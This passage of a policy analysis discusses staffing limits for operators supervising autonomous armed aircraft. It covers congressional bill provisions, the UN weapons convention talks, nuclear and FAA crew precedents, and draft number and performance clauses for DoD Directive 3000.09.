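None of the questions concerns how many weapons an operator supervises. The last one covers staffing, including whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has people dedicated to civilian harm, but those people would analyse risks, not watch the aircraft. A thorough answer on friendly fire might describe crews. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the following week that Gallego had not heard back.

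A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text does not require this. If the drafters added such a rule, and "in the loop" meant approving each attack, the unit could no longer let its aircraft attack by themselves, however many operators it had. It could still assign all twenty aircraft to one person, who would approve targets one by one while the other aircraft waited.

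Others have suggested changing the definitions. CSIS wants the department to treat the whole software-driven chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Senior officials might then have to review the console with twelve targets a minute, which is now exempt. Just Security prefers updating the existing definitions to overhauling them. A clearer definition of "specific target group", for example, would settle whether drones hunting scattered tanks need the review. Changes like these would affect which weapons the officials review, but would not give them a standard for crew size.

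### What Congress may put into law

According to NOTUS, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would bar the military from using AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon, to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not explain what that judgment involves.

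Putting the phrase into a statute would stop the department from dropping it without Congress. A commander still would not know whether one operator for 20 aircraft is acceptable, and the unit could make the same arguments about the statute that it now makes about the directive. The unit could also argue that the rule concerns planning an attack, which people finish before takeoff.

Another part of the bill may be more useful to someone worried about small crews. It would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the department to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. If the reports included how many operators were on duty and how many weapons they were watching, committee staff could compare crews after a few years. Without those figures, staff would find it hard to tell whether a rise in incidents was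 due to the software, the crews or more flying.

Senators from both parties want some legislation, though for different reasons. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat who wrote some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update but that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions to use force into law. None of the three suggested a limit on the number of weapons per operator.

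The bill had not reached the Senate floor by mid-June. Its rules on human judgment and testing and its proposed robotics command could change or be dropped before Congress passes a final version.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding. In September, Adevărul, relaying the Washington Post, reported that the United States and Russia had weakened the rules on control. Negotiators reportedly removed a requirement that a person verify targets.

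That requirement would have affected the unit more than anything else under discussion. If a person had to verify each target before an attack, and verification took 30 seconds, a lone operator could clear two attacks a minute. When 12 aircraft found targets at the same time, the last would wait six minutes instead of attacking without human review. The operator could still nominally supervise 20 aircraft, but they could attack only as fast as one person could verify their targets.

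However, "verify" would need a definition, or hurried clicks at the console with twelve targets a minute would count as verification. States would have to specify what the person must know before approving a target, or how often operators have rejected wrong targets in tests.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the countries gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

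About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal. The ICRC pointed to wider support in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where 163 states approved a resolution in October calling for an instrument. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a state can vote for negotiations without agreeing that the result should bind it.

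Some ICRC recommendations could limit operators' workload. Since 2021 the ICRC has called for human supervision with timely intervention and for limits on where, how long and at what scale autonomous weapons operate. If states defined "timely" in seconds in a treaty, a crew that could not intervene that fast would be too small. If the United States joined that treaty, the limit would bind the unit under paragraph 1.2.b of the directive, which requires operators to follow applicable treaties. No such limit is likely to affect the unit's plan soon, because the expert group is at work until 2028 and the United States opposes binding rules.

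### Two civilian rules that set a minimum

American regulators have set crew minimums for other machines that one person might supervise several of at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing table, in section 50.54(m) of its rules, sets the minimum licensed staff for each shift at a nuclear power station. A station with one operating reactor needs two senior operators and two operators, and a station running two reactors from one control room needs only one more operator. A licensed person must also be at the controls of each fuelled reactor at all times.

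Plants' technical specifications typically let a shift run below the minimum for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent, provided that managers act immediately to find a replacement. The staffing rule is also a condition of the operating licence, so the commission can fine the company or order a shutdown if it is broken, whereas no comparable outside body can ground the unit's aircraft.

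The table has no entry for more than two reactors run from one control room. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant whose operators would run up to 12 small reactors from one control room, and it asked for an exemption. It put crews through demanding scenarios in a simulator and measured their performance, workload and awareness of what the plant was doing. The commission's staff accepted six licensed operators for all 12 reactors and, after further trials, three.

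The unit could cite this as a precedent, since three people for 12 reactors is 1:4 and the regulator reached that figure by testing. But the reactors do not depend on their operators for safety in the way the aircraft do. NuScale designed them to shut down and cool themselves without anyone acting in the accidents that the design had to withstand, whereas an unwatched aircraft in the hypothetical case attacks. The comparison would be closer if the aircraft broke off whenever nobody had checked the target.

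The Federal Aviation Administration has a simpler rule for small civilian drones. Under section 107.35 of its regulations, nobody may fly or act as the visual observer for more than one at a time. If the same rule covered the twenty aircraft, the unit would need twenty operators, and even the 1:4 crew would be illegal without special permission.

The FAA can waive its limit on how many drones one pilot may fly at once if the pilot shows that the flight will be safe. Companies that stage drone light shows rely on these waivers, and one pilot can run hundreds of drones. The drones follow planned paths over an area closed to spectators, so the pilot mainly has to be able to stop the show. One abort button for all the drones would be enough for that, but an operator of armed aircraft also has to notice when one of them has selected the wrong target.

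### A number clause

The directive could follow the same pattern with a fixed limit and a written exception:

> While operator-supervised autonomous weapons can attack, each operator will supervise no more than four of them and have no other duties. Every platform or munition that can select a target by itself counts as one weapon. The officials who approve a weapon under this directive may set a different limit for it in writing.

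Without the second sentence, the unit could call its twenty aircraft one "weapon system" and report a ratio of 1:1. The words "able to attack" let one person watch all the aircraft on the way to the area, as the Air Force lets one pilot do with an MQ-9 in quiet phases of flight. The figure of four comes from the invented case, and a real drafter would need test results to choose a number.

The military would object most strongly that the clause weakens defence against large attacks. Suppose 40 enemy drones approach a base that has 40 autonomous interceptors and two operators. Under the clause, only eight interceptors could be in the air at once, and the enemy could get past them by sending the drones together. An exemption for defensive weapons would solve this, but it would remove the limit where an operator is most likely to be overloaded. The approving officials could instead set a higher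 limit for shooting down uncrewed targets over a base, since a mistake there is less likely to kill anyone.

Commanders could also object that a published limit would help an enemy, but the department could publish the clause and classify the limit for each weapon. The objection about cost is harder to answer, because a service might reasonably prefer to spend the pay of about 16 extra people on better sensors or software.

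The clause would also give the services a reason to stop supervising weapons. It covers only weapons that operators watch, so a service short of people could avoid the limit by removing the abort control. This would not add a review step for an offensive weapon, which needs senior review either way. The drafters should require the service to show the senior reviewers why supervision is impracticable before they approve an unsupervised version of a supervised weapon.

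### A performance clause

The other approach is to fix the result that a crew must achieve:

> The military department will test an operator-supervised autonomous weapon before fielding it, and again before reducing its crew or giving each operator more weapons. Each test will use the smallest crew and the most simultaneous attacks the department plans to allow. To pass, operators must stop at least 80 percent of attacks on wrong targets in time and let at least 90 percent of attacks on correct targets continue. Commanders will not use a smaller crew, or allow more simultaneous attacks, than the department has tested successfully.

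The second percentage is necessary because an operator who aborts every attack would also stop every wrong one. The last sentence sets a limit, based on the test result, that an inspector can check against the console logs.

The figures are again invented. In the earlier case of 12 simultaneous attacks, five operators who share the work would pass with 83% and a lone operator would fail with 17%, if operators always recognise a wrong target when they look. If each of the five instead handled a fixed group of four aircraft, the crew could score as little as 50%, which would also fail.

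| Plan for the twenty aircraft | Number clause | Performance clause |
|---|---|---|
| Five operators who share the work | Complies | Passes narrowly |
| Five operators with fixed groups of four | Complies | Fails if the attacks come from three groups |
| One operator | Breaches the limit | Fails |
| One operator, with software that releases attacks 30 seconds apart | Breaches the limit unless officials have raised it | Could pass |
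| No operator and no abort control | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Testing officers would object that the pass mark is hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a crew stops at least 80% of wrong attacks, they could present 14 wrong targets and allow no misses. But a crew that stops 95% of wrong attacks would pass that test only about half the time (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49%). With 22 wrong targets and one miss allowed, the same crew would pass about 70% of the time. Adding more targets would improve the odds, but it would take more simulator time and make the exercise less realistic.

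Combat commanders would worry more about delay. If two of the five operators were wounded, the unit could not wait weeks for a test of a three-person crew. The department could avoid that delay by testing several crew sizes in advance and listing how many aircraft each may run, much as the nuclear table lists reactors and staff. A short grace period like the one for nuclear plants would cover the first hours. A weapon whose software changes every few weeks is a harder case, because an update can alter how attacks bunch together. The clause as drafted favors speed and would not require a new test after such an update.

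According to the revised targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, AI will "increase the tempo of operations". An officer could cite this to argue against requiring American crews to be able to check their own attacks, since a crew bound by that rule may lose to an enemy whose weapons attack without waiting for anyone. The argument is convincing for missile defence, where seconds decide whether people survive, but weaker for aircraft hunting lorries, which could often wait another minute.

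A subtler objection is that the clause measures the operator's performance, while the risk to civilians depends on how many wrong attacks get through in total. Suppose improved software chose a wrong target only once in 1,000 attacks. A lone operator who stopped 40% of those errors would let through 0.6 wrong attacks per 1,000, compared with ten for the original crew and software in the earlier figures. The clause would forbid this safer arrangement and allow the original one.

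The department could set the pass mark as the number of wrong attacks per 1,000 that neither the software nor the crew prevents. This is fairer when the software's error rate is well known. But the operator is there partly in case the estimate is wrong, as it was when the Army relied on Patriot crews to catch mistakes it had not trained them to recognise. A sensible compromise would let a service use the combined figure only after the software had performed as well as estimated in operations, not just in the service's own trials.

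The department could combine a numeric limit with a performance test. The FAA and the nuclear regulator both start with a number and let applicants earn an exception, and the directive could do the same by allowing more than four aircraft per operator only after a successful performance test. The unit could then get its plan approved, but it would have to produce the evidence before moving the four operators. The services would run most of these tests, so DOT&E would need to approve the scenarios and see the results.
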